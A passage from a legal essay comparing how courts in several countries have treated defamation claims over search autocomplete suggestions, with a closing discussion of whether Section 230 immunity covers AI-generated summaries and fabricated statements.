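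The appeal court reversed this in 2009. It conceded that the phrases looked derogatory but said they carried no real praise or blame, because they reflected past searches and Baidu had not created them to attack anyone. *Analysis on the Attribution Path of Search Engine "Algorithm Infringement"* (He, Peng and Liu, 2020) argues that the court should have decided whether the words injured Jinde before considering whether Baidu was at fault. Injury depends on how a reasonable reader understands the words, but the court used the absence of fault as evidence that there was no injury. By that logic, "Jinde swindler" would damage the company if an employee typed it but not if a program generated it, although customers would see the same words.

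### Does a suggestion only report what others search for?

This was the main defence in Pinerolo, Beijing and the second Milan case. It would be convincing if the search box displayed something like "250 people searched for tobin marrask fraud last month", but autocomplete gives no number or date. It shows a few phrases from a much longer list, and curious clicks may keep some of them there. Google also edits the list. *Is Google liable for Autocomplete results?* quotes Google's explanation that it removed terms often used to find pirated material, in addition to the categories that the Paris judges had noticed. The Milan judge's finding in 2013 that Google did not influence the suggestions was therefore too generous, because Google excluded some kinds of popular query even though it did not choose *setta*.

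The Pinerolo judge's comparison with a question is harder to dismiss. Someone who types "arrested" after a name has not accused anybody, so Google has no accusation to repeat. Christian Gomille later made the same comparison but did not think it settled the matter. On his theory, the outcome in Pinerolo would have depended on what the entrepreneur's letter to Google proved. The court did not reach that issue because it considered the comparison enough to show that there was no statement.

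The German court reasoned that users expect a factual link because Google built the feature to be helpful. That is more persuasive than the view that the words mean nothing until someone opens the results, because a suggestion has to mean something to help people search. The meaning is often vague, and *setta* (sect) is vaguer than *truffatore* (fraudster), since people disagree about what makes a group a sect. Courts could have used that difference to separate strong claims from weak ones, but the Milan judge's reasoning in 2013 would have covered *truffatore* just as well.

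A suggestion can also do harm when it reports searches accurately and nobody has lied. In 2012 the French anti-racism organization SOS Racisme and several other groups, including the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued Google over suggestions that added *juif* (Jewish) to people's names. Calling someone Jewish is not defamatory, and some of the people concerned were Jewish. The groups objected that Google had turned some users' habit of sorting people by origin into a prompt for everyone else. Proof that the query was popular would not answer that objection and, if anything, would support it.

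### Does the operator have to mean it?

The courts disagreed partly because the claimants chose to sue under different laws. An insult expresses contempt, so it is reasonable for a court to ask who felt it, and courts applying French press law look for a responsible human being. Article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code covers negligent as well as deliberate harm, so the first Milan court could ignore Google's intentions. The Pinerolo judge required malice, which fits criminal defamation better than a civil claim for removal.

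The French ruling is therefore narrower than it looks. It concerned an insult, and the same chamber of the Cour de cassation had treated automatic suggestions differently in a copyright case eleven months earlier. A record producers' association, SNEP, wanted Google to stop suggesting terms linked with piracy. The appeal court refused, but in *Arrêt n° 832 (pourvoi n° 11-20.358)* (2012) the Cour de cassation overturned that decision under the Intellectual Property Code. According to IRIS Legal Observations, it reasoned that the feature made infringement easier and that blocking the suggestions could help prevent it, even if this was only partly effective. SNEP did not have to show that Google wanted people to pirate music. The suggestions were automatic in both cases, so automation does not rule out an order when the legal rule is about preventing harm.

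The argument from intent is also harder to make once the company has received a complaint. Before then, nobody there has formed a view of the phrase, but afterwards somebody has read it and decided to leave it in place. He and colleagues conclude that technical neutrality should excuse the first harm but not a failure to stop it from growing. The Jinde trial court and the Paris appeal court had both reasoned similarly.

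Google can reasonably reply that a company that keeps a suggestion after a complaint may not know whether the complaint is true, and that leaving the words up is not the same as endorsing them. If Marrask writes that he is no fraud, Google has only his word, which is a good reason to ask for evidence with the complaint. But a company has not tried to find out whether a complaint is true if it answers that its system is automatic, as Google told Lyonnaise de Garantie, or that it cannot deal with individual requests, as Google told R.S.

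### How much would users lose?

In Milan, Google argued that its software could not separate good words from bad ones without compromising the whole service, because the same word can be harmless in one combination and damaging in another. The judges replied that the businessman had asked only for one pairing to be removed, not for advance filtering. They also considered autocomplete merely a convenience, and thought users would be as free to search as before if it were changed or even removed. Google also warned that users might sue it for interfering with their content. The judges dismissed this because removing a pairing does not delete anyone's page.

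This is a strong argument about any single phrase, but it undervalues the feature. A suggestion saves a few keystrokes for people who already suspect a trader, but it is worth much more to people who suspect nothing, because it gives them a reason to look. Google made a related argument to the Cour de cassation, citing the right to freedom of expression in article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It argued that people should not be able to block search help just because it might turn up something unpleasant about them. The Paris appeal judges had rejected this argument because the pages behind the suggestion contained little beyond unsupported attacks, and the Cour de cassation decided the case on other grounds.

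The appeal judges were right to look at those pages. Prompting people to investigate is valuable if there is something to find, and judges cannot tell that from search counts alone. Ren's former employer was a matter of record, and a prospective student might well want to know about it. Lyonnaise de Garantie's customers who followed the suggestion would have found a dispute involving somebody else.

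## When is a search company a publisher in Australia, Hong Kong and England?

The Cour de cassation found Google not liable because nobody there had meant anything by the word *escroc*. That would be almost irrelevant to common-law judges, who start from the rule that anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating defamatory words to a third person publishes them, whatever they knew or intended. Australia's highest court, the High Court, applied this rule in *Webb v Bloch* (1928), when it held several representatives of wheat growers liable for a libellous circular that their solicitor had written. Some of them didn't know what it said, but they had approved the plan to send one. The court applied the rule again in 2021 to media companies that had encouraged strangers to comment on their Facebook pages.

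On its own, the rule would treat newsagents, lending libraries and people who deliver parcels as publishers, all examples discussed in the High Court of Australia's *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022). Judges softened it with the defence of innocent dissemination, which is open to people who play only a subordinate part in publication. Cheung explains in *Defaming by Suggestion* that defendants must prove their innocence, which includes showing that nothing about the work or how it reached them should have made them suspect a libel.

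A first or main publisher, such as a newspaper, cannot use the defence. In *Oriental Press Group v Fevaworks*, a 2013 case about an online forum, Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal defined a main publisher as someone who knows the gist of the material and has a realistic chance of stopping it. The forum received up to 5,000 posts an hour, so its operators knew too little about any one post to count as main publishers.

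A search company can therefore argue that it took no part in publishing a suggestion, or that it took part innocently. The first argument is more useful to the company because it can end a case without any inquiry into its conduct. To succeed with the second, the company must produce evidence of what its staff knew and what they did about it.

### Janice Duffy and "psychic stalker"

Six articles about Janice Duffy, who lived in Adelaide, appeared on an American website called Ripoff Report, and other sites picked them up. She asked Google to remove the text and links from its results. According to *Google liable for defamation through search and autocomplete features* (Sookman, 2015), Google removed the Ripoff Report pages only after many attempts, and left the copies on other sites. She also told Google that searches for her name produced the suggestion "janice duffy psychic stalker", but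 Google did not remove it.

Skinner (2015), in *Case Law, Australia*, reports that Duffy added the suggestion to her existing lawsuit. Google denied publishing anything and denied that the material had the meanings she alleged. It also pleaded innocent dissemination, truth and qualified privilege, which protects some communications to people with a legitimate interest in receiving them.

In October 2015 Justice Blue of the Supreme Court of South Australia held that Google was a publisher. Algorithms had generated or retrieved all of the material, but according to DWW's *Automation no autocomplete defence*, the judge thought this no longer helped Google once Duffy had complained, because its staff then knew about the material and their acts or omissions kept it online. Courts in Paris and Beijing had used similar reasoning before higher courts overruled them.

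It is less clear whether Google was liable for the suggestion itself. DWW and WILMap's entry on the later appeal both include autocomplete in the finding of liability, but Inforrm's (2016) report of the damages ruling lists only the extracts in the search results and the pages behind them. The High Court of Australia later criticized judges in Victoria for using Blue's findings about autocomplete to conclude that a different set of suggestions could not be defamatory. It would have been odd to rely on those findings if Blue had held that "psychic stalker" was defamatory on its own. *Duffy* is therefore better authority on who publishes a suggestion after a complaint than on whether a suggestion made up of a name and two other words can be defamatory.

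Duffy won A$100,000, and Google lost its appeal in October 2017. The appeal judges all agreed that Google was a publisher, although the chief justice dissented on qualified privilege, according to Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Australia*.

By then she had sued again. About a year after the first trial, she found that nearly identical results had returned. Google insisted that she give it the full address of each page, according to Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again*. She won this case too, in February 2023. Sookman's *Search engine liability for defamation* (2023) reports that the court held a search engine could be liable for failing to stop defamatory results from returning after a complaint. The parties settled confidentially just before the trial on damages. Document Women's *Google settles 12-year-long defamation battle with Dr Janice Duffy* notes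 that she had handled most of the litigation without a lawyer.

### What can "michael trkulja criminal" mean?

In 2018, the High Court of Australia considered the meaning of autocomplete suggestions. *The Ordinary, Reasonable Search Engine User* (Rolph, 2017) describes the case as the court's first on a search engine's liability for defamation. Michael Trkulja had already won damages from Google over material connecting him with Melbourne's criminal underworld. He sued again over image results that mixed his photograph with those of convicted criminals, and over suggestions such as "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja melbourne underworld crime".

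Trkulja had written to Google in December 2012. The following month, Google blocked some of the suggestions on its Australian site, without admitting liability, but refused to remove the images. When he sued, Google asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. The first judge refused, but Victoria's Court of Appeal sided with Google. The appeal court thought every user would realize that no person could have compiled so many results so quickly, and would see that some had little to do with the search. It dismissed the complaint about the suggestions partly because Google had said in an affidavit that a user's earlier searches strongly influence what autocomplete offers.

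In *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018), five judges of the High Court of Australia unanimously revived the case. They said the Court of Appeal had asked what it thought the results meant, when the question at this stage was what a jury could reasonably think they conveyed. A court has to consider the most damaging meaning that ordinary, reasonable people could take from the material. Such people read casually and draw unflattering conclusions more readily than lawyers do.

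The judges would not assume that all these people understand search engines, since some know far more than others about where results come from and what Google contributes to them. The court left open how much knowledge the law should attribute to an ordinary user. It suggested that the answer might depend on evidence, and that first-time users might need to be treated separately from experienced ones. This was more careful than the approach of the Cologne appeal judges, who saw no need for a study of users. Because the question stayed open, Google could not win on its own description of its software before Trkulja had a chance to challenge it.

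Google had won an earlier High Court case about misleading advertisements among its search results. Users could see that the words in those advertisements came from the advertiser, because its web address appeared beside them. The judges found no comparable sign to show users that Google had played no part in connecting Trkulja with crime. An autocomplete suggestion gives even less indication of its source than a search result does, because it appears in Google's own search box without a web address.

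The Court of Appeal had also worried about how many people could sue if Trkulja was right. The image results included a former police chief and Marlon Brando as the Godfather. The High Court replied that a long list of potential claimants did not make the reasoning wrong, though such cases might depend more on the defence of innocent dissemination than on what the results could mean.

According to LSJ's *Googling defamation law*, the court said it was strongly arguable that Google had published the material, but didn't find that Google had done so or that any suggestion was defamatory. The judges said much less about the suggestions than about the photographs.

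At a trial, Google could have pointed to the other phrases on the same lists. One list offered "lawyer", "email" and "wiki" after Trkulja's name, as well as "criminal". A jury might conclude that these were topics other people had searched for. It might equally think that "criminal" described him, because that word can describe a person and "email" can't. Unlike the BGH's test of a factual link between the name and the word, the Australian test can account for this difference because it depends on what each phrase could convey to a reader.

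### Why a link is not publication

Four years later the High Court limited what counts as publishing. Police had charged George Defteros, a criminal lawyer, with conspiracy to murder in 2004, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2005. In 2016 a search for his name still produced a link to an article from *The Age* about the charges, "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The title and the short extract beneath it were not defamatory, but the trial judge found that the article was, because it suggested that he had become a friend of criminals and not just their lawyer. She ordered Google to pay him A$40,000 and compared the company to a librarian who fetches a book and marks the relevant page.

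The High Court reversed this by five votes to two. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson instead compared Google to someone who gives directions to a shop that sells the magazine. A link shows people that a page exists and makes it easy to reach, but it doesn't communicate the page's contents. Google had not written the article, encouraged anyone to write it or provided the website where it appeared. The judges drew heavily on *Crookes v Newton*, a 2011 case in which Canada's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about hyperlinks.

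Justice Gageler agreed but thought a search engine could do more than provide a neutral reference. In an English case from 1894, a man sat on a stool and kept pointing at a libellous placard so that passers-by would read it, and the court treated him as a publisher. Gageler put the extracts in Duffy's search results in that category because their wording enticed people to click for more. In dissent, Justice Keane thought Google had taken part in publishing the article because it had designed its system to bring users to such pages and the system had done so.

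The decision does little to protect Google from claims over its autocomplete suggestions. Google itself displays the text of a suggestion, so a claimant doesn't have to show that the company is responsible for someone else's page. Kiefel and Gleeson accepted that search results may themselves contain defamatory words. Gageler protected ordinary results because he saw them as helpful answers to an inquiry the user had started. That reason is harder to apply to suggestions, since someone who has typed only "janice duffy" has not asked whether she is a stalker.

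A suggestion could even make Google responsible for some of the pages it leads to. If a user clicks on "tobin marrask fraud", Google runs that search and returns matching pages. Marrask could argue that Google had drawn attention to the accusation, much as the man on the stool did. This argument extends Gageler's reasoning beyond the facts of his case, and it would be weak if the pages were harmless, as they were in the Milan case of 2011. *Google's defamation liability* (Sookman, 2022) identifies enticement and endorsement as the two remaining routes to liability for a linked page.

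*Defteros* also casts doubt on the usual explanation of *Duffy*. Kiefel and Gleeson said that a complaint has no bearing on whether someone has published defamatory matter, though it may affect whether they did so innocently. On that view, Google publishes a suggestion when a user first sees it, not when its staff decide to ignore a complaint. This probably makes little difference to when Google has to pay, because it can usually show that it didn't know about the suggestion before the complaint. But Google would have to prove that it published innocently, and a court could ask whether it was negligent not to have noticed the suggestion sooner.

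It is uncertain how firmly the decision settles any of this. UTS (2022) stresses that the majority's conclusions were limited and that the seven judges wrote five separate judgments. A *Sydney Law Review* case note, *Google LLC v Defteros* (2023), questions whether those judgments contain a clear binding rule and considers how the ruling fits into the national defamation reforms then under way.

Those reforms produced a statutory exemption for search engines in 2024. The reasoning in *Defteros* supports exempting results that direct users to other people's pages. It offers much less support for exempting an autocomplete suggestion, which need not correspond to any page, or an AI Overview, in which Google's model writes the sentences.

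### Albert Yeung and the triads

Albert Yeung founded a company that manages some of Hong Kong's best-known celebrities. SCMP's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules* reports that when people typed his name into Google, it suggested "triad" and the names of two triad gangs, "Sun Yee On" and "14K". Yeung wanted compensation and an order to remove the suggestions. Because Google is an American company, he needed the court's permission to serve the claim abroad, which required him to show a good arguable case. Google asked the court to cancel the permission.

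Google argued that it was a passive facilitator because its software assembled the suggestions without human involvement. In August 2014 Deputy High Court Judge Marlene Ng rejected the application. She said that Google's algorithms recombine and aggregate data, so it was questionable whether the search engine was a neutral tool.

Ng explained this more fully that October in *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), in the Hong Kong Court of First Instance. She reasoned that autocomplete reduces a mass of searches and web content to a few keywords, whereas a hyperlink arguably only tells people where to find something. She thought the short extracts in search results were closer to autocomplete suggestions than to hyperlinks, because the search engine has to deal with a page's content to produce them.

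The word "recombines" fits systems that build new phrases. It fits less well when a system ranks logged queries by frequency, because an earlier user may have typed the exact words "albert yeung triad". Ng did not need to distinguish between the two kinds of system. Even when the software only selects a logged query, Google has chosen which few phrases to show to someone who didn't ask for them, and that is probably enough participation to make it a publisher under the common-law rule.

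Ng said in October that she had found Google to be arguably a publisher, though "not necessarily or definitively" one. Several accounts made her ruling sound more conclusive. SCMP wrote that Google could "be legally regarded" as a publisher, and Cheung wrote that Ng had found it was definitely one. Ng also didn't decide whether the suggestions were defamatory, because Google had not disputed that for the purposes of its application.

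It can also be hard to prove that anyone saw a suggestion. Yeung's evidence of publication was that his own staff and agents had run searches. Google argued that these didn't amount to genuine publication to third parties and that the claim did not justify the cost of a trial. It relied on *Bleyer v Google*, decided in New South Wales a week after Ng's August ruling. The judge there had stopped a claim over search results when the claimant could identify only three people who had seen them. Ng thought Yeung's position was different because a court could infer a wider audience from his fame and from how commonly people look each other up online.

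Ng then had to consider whether Google was a main or a subordinate publisher, a question that Cheung thinks the common law is badly equipped to answer. Google designs the system and can block a phrase, but nobody there knows what a particular user will see. Under the *Fevaworks* test, that lack of knowledge should make Google a subordinate publisher until someone complains, so it could use the defence of innocent dissemination. Instead of relying on the old categories, Cheung describes Google's role as interactive, neither wholly active nor wholly passive, and would make it liable if it failed to act on a substantiated complaint. The BGH had reached much the same practical result the year before through different reasoning.

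Ng gave Google permission to appeal on 29 October 2014. She was not persuaded that her decision was wrong, but she wanted guidance from a higher court because judges in different countries disagreed about search engines. Chan reported the decision in the *South China Morning Post*. No appeal judgment appears to have followed, and the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Internet intermediaries Liability in Defamation* (2020), a competition essay, gives the permission to appeal as the latest development.

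Hong Kong's Court of Appeal allowed another claim against Google to go ahead in 2018. A newspaper company, Oriental Press Group, complained that it appeared in the results when its lawyers searched in Chinese for "white powder newspaper". Lau explains in *Google faces libel suit in Hong Kong for 'white powder' search result* that white powder is Cantonese slang for heroin, and that the company said the results implied it had been founded on drug money. The appeal was again about whether the claimant could serve court papers abroad. It also concerned completed searches, in which the lawyers had typed the damaging words themselves.

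### England starts from knowledge

English judges have been more willing to hold that an online service is not a publisher at all. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a company selling distance-learning courses in computer game design sued over web forum posts that accused it of fraud. It also sued Google, whose search results showed an extract linking the company to the word "scam".

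Justice Eady ruled for Google. As Cheung explains, he began with what the defendant knew, whereas an Australian judge would ask whether it had taken part in the publication. Google's web-crawling software had found the text and matched it to a user's search without human involvement, so Google lacked the mental element he considered necessary for publication. He also accepted that Google had no effective way to stop the extract from appearing.

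The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Google's blogging service in *Tamiz v Google* (2013). It held that Google had not published defamatory comments on a blog before it received a complaint, but left open whether it became a publisher afterwards. It might have done so under the reasoning in *Byrne v Deane* (1937), a case about a notice on a golf club's wall. The judges there reasoned that people who control a noticeboard may become publishers of a libel if they leave it up after learning of it.

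In *Fevaworks*, Hong Kong's highest court rejected the English approach because it builds the test for innocent dissemination into the definition of publication. That objection is doctrinally sound, and the choice of approach affects the burden of proof. A claimant in England must show that the company knew enough to count as a publisher, while in Hong Kong the company must show that it didn't know and was not careless. The judge in *Bleyer* preferred the English view, so Australian courts were divided before the High Court intervened.

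No English court appears to have given judgment on autocomplete. Google would have a good chance of defeating a claim about the period before a complaint, because its staff know no more about a new suggestion than about a new extract. *Metropolitan* would help it less after a complaint, because Eady thought Google could not effectively suppress the extract in that case. But Google can block a particular suggestion, as it did for some of the phrases about Trkulja, though repeated failures like the one in the Cologne case of November 2014 show that this isn't always easy.

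A suggestion also differs from an extract because there may be no one else to sue. The text in *Metropolitan* came from a forum, and the company was also suing the forum's operator. Under the Defamation Act 2013, English claimants can now generally sue a secondary publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue the people who wrote or published the statement. The nearest thing to an author of "tobin marrask fraud" is several hundred strangers who each typed a query, and none of them told Google to show it to anyone.

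## Does the American immunity for online services cover suggestions and generated text?

In the United States, Section 230 may protect Google from liability for search suggestions drawn from what other people typed. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". If the people who typed "tobin marrask fraud" provided the phrase, Marrask cannot sue Google as its publisher, no matter how damaging the phrase is or how often he has complained.

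The dispute is then about who provided the information. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" on the internet. More than one person can fit that description, so a company that helped develop a statement has no protection even if a user started it.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service, according to Kozinski's (2008) opinion in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com*, the leading judicial opinion on the law's definition of a content provider. Prodigy's message boards received over 60,000 posts a day, and it deleted some that it considered offensive or in bad taste. In 1995 a court held that this made Prodigy the publisher of a libellous post it had left up,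 so a service that deleted nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty for moderation. It also ruled out an argument that succeeded in Paris in the Lyonnaise de Garantie case, where the appeal judges treated Google's use of filters as a reason to hold it liable.

American courts went further and decided that the immunity applies even after a service receives a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court reasoned that a service facing liability for millions of messages might severely restrict what people could post. R.S. won half of his case in Cologne because Google had refused to act on his email. Under *Zeran*, that refusal would not have made Google liable, as long as the suggestion counted as somebody else's information.

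### Three lawsuits and one ruling

Beverly Stayart, a genealogist and animal rights campaigner in Wisconsin, found that search engines suggested "bev stayart levitra". Levitra is a drug for erectile dysfunction. She sued Yahoo twice and then, in 2010, Google. She accused Google of using her name for advertising without her consent, which Wisconsin law forbids, but did not claim defamation.

In *Stayart v. Google Inc*, federal trial judge Adelman (2011) remarked that Section 230 effectively protects search engines that display unflattering information from third parties, and that Stayart was trying to get around it. But he dismissed the case because she had not alleged facts showing that Google used her name for advertising. The appeals court affirmed without ruling on Section 230. Writing for that court in *Beverly Stayart v. Google Incorporated*, Williams (2013) found that the search phrase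 at issue had become a matter of public interest, mainly because Stayart had already sued Yahoo over it, and that any connection between her name and Google's advertising revenue was incidental.

Guy Hingston, an Australian cancer surgeon, sued Google in California in December 2012 over the suggestion "guy hingston bankrupt". He pleaded false light, a claim similar to defamation that covers false implications. Jeff Hermes, in *Filing Lawsuits in the United States over Google Autocomplete is*, thought the case was hopeless. He argued that Section 230 applied because users had typed the words and Google had not altered them. He also argued that the phrase implied only that somebody had once searched for it, perhaps with a different Guy Hingston in mind.

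Hingston withdrew the suit on 7 March 2013, before a judge had decided it. MediaPost's *Doctor Withdraws Lawsuit About Google's Autocomplete Suggestions* notes that the court papers gave no reason. He told a reporter he preferred to concentrate on surgery, according to the Newcastle Herald's *Australian doctor withdraws lawsuit against Google*. The newspaper added that he had been made bankrupt in 2009 but that the bankruptcy was later declared invalid. This would have complicated any argument about whether the suggestion was false.

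The only ruling on this point is *Obado v. Magedson*, decided by a federal judge in New Jersey in July 2014. Dennis Obado sued nearly twenty defendants, including Google and Yahoo, for $500 million, mainly over posts about him on Ripoff Report and other websites. He also objected to suggested search terms such as "Dennis Obado and criminal". Judge Pisano dismissed all his claims and held that a search engine does not lose its immunity by automatically suggesting search terms, because the suggestions show "only that other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with certain terms.

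The trial ruling in Obado is very weak precedent. Pisano discussed suggestions in one paragraph, relied on the Stayart trial ruling, which was decided on a different issue, and marked his opinion as not for publication. Obado had no lawyer who might have argued that Google helped develop the phrase. The Third Circuit's *Obado v. Magedson* (2015) upheld the dismissal in an opinion that does not bind later courts and does not discuss suggested search terms. The law professor Eric Goldman (2015), in *Catching Up on Section 230 Cases From the Past 18 Months*, still considered the trial ruling significant. It probably reflects how most American judges would have decided the question at the time, but nobody has tested its reasoning in a properly argued appeal.

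Pisano also pointed out that Obado could sue the bloggers. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about blog posts, but it does not help someone complaining about a suggestion that no identifiable person published.

### The material contribution test

American courts often use a test from the Roommates.com case to decide who has "developed" information. The website matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted them. Before using it, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and they chose their roommate preferences from menus. Housing groups said this was unlawful discrimination. The company replied that its users had supplied the answers.

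Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided the case in 2008. The majority held that the company was partly responsible for the profiles because it had written the questions, required people to answer them and used the answers to hide listings. The company kept its immunity for a blank box in which subscribers could describe themselves, even though some used it to ask for roommates of a particular race.

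Writing for the majority, Kozinski observed that "development" in its broadest sense would include almost anything a website does. He limited it to "materially contributing to" the content's "alleged unlawfulness". An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message or trims it for length stays immune, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses immunity because the deletion contributes to the libel.

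Three judges dissented in part. They thought Congress had meant to protect the sorting and searching of other people's content, and that the test left websites unsure where immunity ended. Kozinski answered that courts should resolve close cases in favor of immunity.

Suppose that Marrask finds four items about himself on Google, all of them false or misleading.

| What the user reads | Where it came from |
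|---|---|
| tobin marrask fraud | Users typed it 250 times last month |
| "Marrask kept my deposit and never ran the course" | Google copied it from a customer's review |
| "A customer reports that Marrask kept a deposit for a course that never took place" | A language model paraphrased the same review |
| "In 2019 a court convicted Marrask of fraud" | A language model wrote it, and no source supports it |

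For each one, a court would ask what makes the text defamatory, who supplied that part, and whether Google added to it.

When Google suggests a popular query that puts Marrask's name beside "fraud", the harm comes from that pairing. Users supplied both words, but Google selected and displayed the phrase. Kozinski did not consider the ordinary work of a search engine to be development. His example was a person who searches for "white roommate", in which case the search engine has contributed nothing unlawful. But that person asked for those words, while someone who has typed only "tobin marrask" has not asked about fraud.

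Another part of the opinion is less helpful to Google. Kozinski discussed a newsletter editor who had published a tipster's email. If the tipster sent it for publication, the editor was immune because the editor had only decided not to reject it. If the editor did not believe the tipster had meant it for publication, the decision to publish was the editor's own, and the editor lost immunity. People type queries to find things, and they don't expect Google to show their words to other users. Pisano did not consider this argument in *Obado*.

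The immunity also requires that somebody typed the phrase. In the law journal note *Cache-22*, Popyer (2016) wrote that search engines would appear to qualify because suggestions consist entirely of real queries. However, Google also draws on word patterns from the web, so not every suggestion is a real query.

Immunity may also depend on what a suggestion means to users. If an American court agreed with Germany's BGH that autocomplete's design leads users to expect a factual link, Marrask could argue that the design supplied part of the accusation. Google would do better to argue, as Hermes did, that a suggestion conveys only what other people have searched for. But if that is right, Marrask would probably lose under defamation law anyway, and Google would hardly need Section 230. Google would still probably win, given Kozinski's instruction about close cases.

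**The copied snippet** is the easiest of the four cases. The customer wrote the accusation and posted it for people to read, and Google reproduced it. Pisano treated search results this way. An extract that reversed the meaning would be an exception, for instance if it cut "It is untrue that" from the start of a sentence. In Kozinski's example, the "not" was deleted deliberately, so it doesn't settle what happens when software makes the cut by accident.

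In the paraphrase, the customer supplied the accusation but Google's model wrote the sentence. Google has a good argument under the material contribution test, because a faithful paraphrase adds nothing defamatory to the review. Marrask could reply that the test defines only "development". The statute also denies protection to whoever is responsible for "creation", and Kozinski insisted that the two words have different meanings. The court would have to decide whether the "information" is the accusation, which the customer created, or the sentence, which Google created.

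Two decisions on other products give Marrask some support. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that a court treated LiveRamp, a data company, as the content provider of dossiers it had compiled about people. Goldman reasonably objected to the court's statement that immunity ends when a company "shapes" content, since every search engine does that to some extent. internetcases' *No Section 230 immunity for healthcare software provider* describes a suit over software that gave patients shortened versions of other companies' drug warnings. The court also refused immunity in that case. However, shortening a warning can itself cause an injury by omitting the danger that mattered to the patient, whereas a shortened false accusation is usually about as harmful as the original.

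Google's position would be much weaker if the model misstated the review. If it had written that "customers" lost their deposits, or that a court had confirmed the story, it would have added to the accusation. The two publishing companies in Munich alleged this type of error.

No customer, journalist or user said that a court had convicted Marrask, so it is hard to see who the other "information content provider" of this fabricated statement could be. Google could point out that the model learned from text written by other people, but Kozinski rejected a similar argument. He wrote that the exception for developers would disappear if a website became immune whenever it used data that originally came from somebody else.

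Whether the immunity applies can depend on what the user typed. If someone writes an accusation against Marrask and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the user has supplied everything defamatory in it, and the chatbot's operator is in much the same position as Kozinski's editor, but a user who asks "Who is Tobin Marrask?" has supplied only a name.

### Would Congress have protected a chatbot?

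The statute offers some support for giving AI summaries immunity. Its list of covered services includes providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. A translation consists entirely of new words, so Congress evidently did not think new wording alone took a service outside the law. But the list only describes the kinds of business that can claim immunity. The business must still show that the information came from somebody else.

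Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same list in February 2023, at the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick, choose, analyze or digest content, and so is not protected. This was a remark during argument about a different technology, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

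The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for extending the immunity. It relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided with *Gonzalez*, in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. On this view, an algorithm is a pipe that carries other people's posts. *Taamneh* is weak support for the argument because it concerned liability for aiding terrorism, and because Twitter's users wrote the posts, whereas a language model changes the content it processes. In a sequel, the firm acknowledged that AI products can combine curation with creation, and asked whether features that modify users' content put immunity at risk.

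Courts might extend the immunity to generated text out of habit. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that judges have stretched Section 230 as far as they can to protect platforms. Some have held that a company is not responsible for the output of a "content neutral" algorithm. A language model could meet that description, since it predicts the next token in the same way whatever the subject. But it also works that way when it invents a criminal conviction, so its neutrality is not evidence that the false claim came from somebody else.

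Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect chatbot output. Courts apply the text Congress passed and need not defer to what a drafter says decades later, but Cox's reading is also the more natural one when a model has made something up.

An AI company may argue that its model only "remixes" training data. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers, borrowing from the law professor Eugene Volokh, that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from defamation. The article adds that the company's argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot published it. Marrask would find this very hard to prove without being able to search the training data. Since Section 230 is a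 defence, it makes more sense to ask the company to find the source.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) reject blanket immunity but also warn against broad liability. They argue that immunity depends on how a system works, and they separately consider a basic model, one that only quotes, one that retrieves documents first and one trained on human feedback. A version of ChatGPT said that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, apparently because he writes about trade secret law. A system that only quoted its sources could not have made that mistake.

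Their approach gives companies a reason to build systems that quote more, since quoting would be safe and paraphrasing risky. People like Lemley would benefit because they could at least trace a quotation to a person, whom they could ask for evidence or sue. Users would get clumsier answers, which seems acceptable when an answer accuses a named person but not when it is about weedkiller.

In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have stated that the immunity does not cover generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it, according to Fortune, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has since continued to campaign to repeal Section 230 altogether. The bill's failure is weak evidence of whether existing law protects generative AI. Walke thought Hawley had proposed the bill in case courts extended the immunity,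 which he could have done even if he believed they shouldn't.

### Meta's advertising tools

The closest American ruling so far concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they lost money in a penny-stock fraud after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads that impersonated well-known business figures, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*. They alleged that the fraudsters made the ads with generative AI tools that Meta supplied. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reported.

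The judge in *Bouck* applied the material contribution test. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) explains that the investors relied on three of Meta's advertising tools, one of which automatically chose the format of the ad each person saw. In passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge compared the case with *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision about fake endorsements of cryptocurrency schemes. The allegation that Meta adjusted the appearance of ads to attract more interest had been enough in *Forrest*, and the judge thought the allegations in *Bouck* were stronger.

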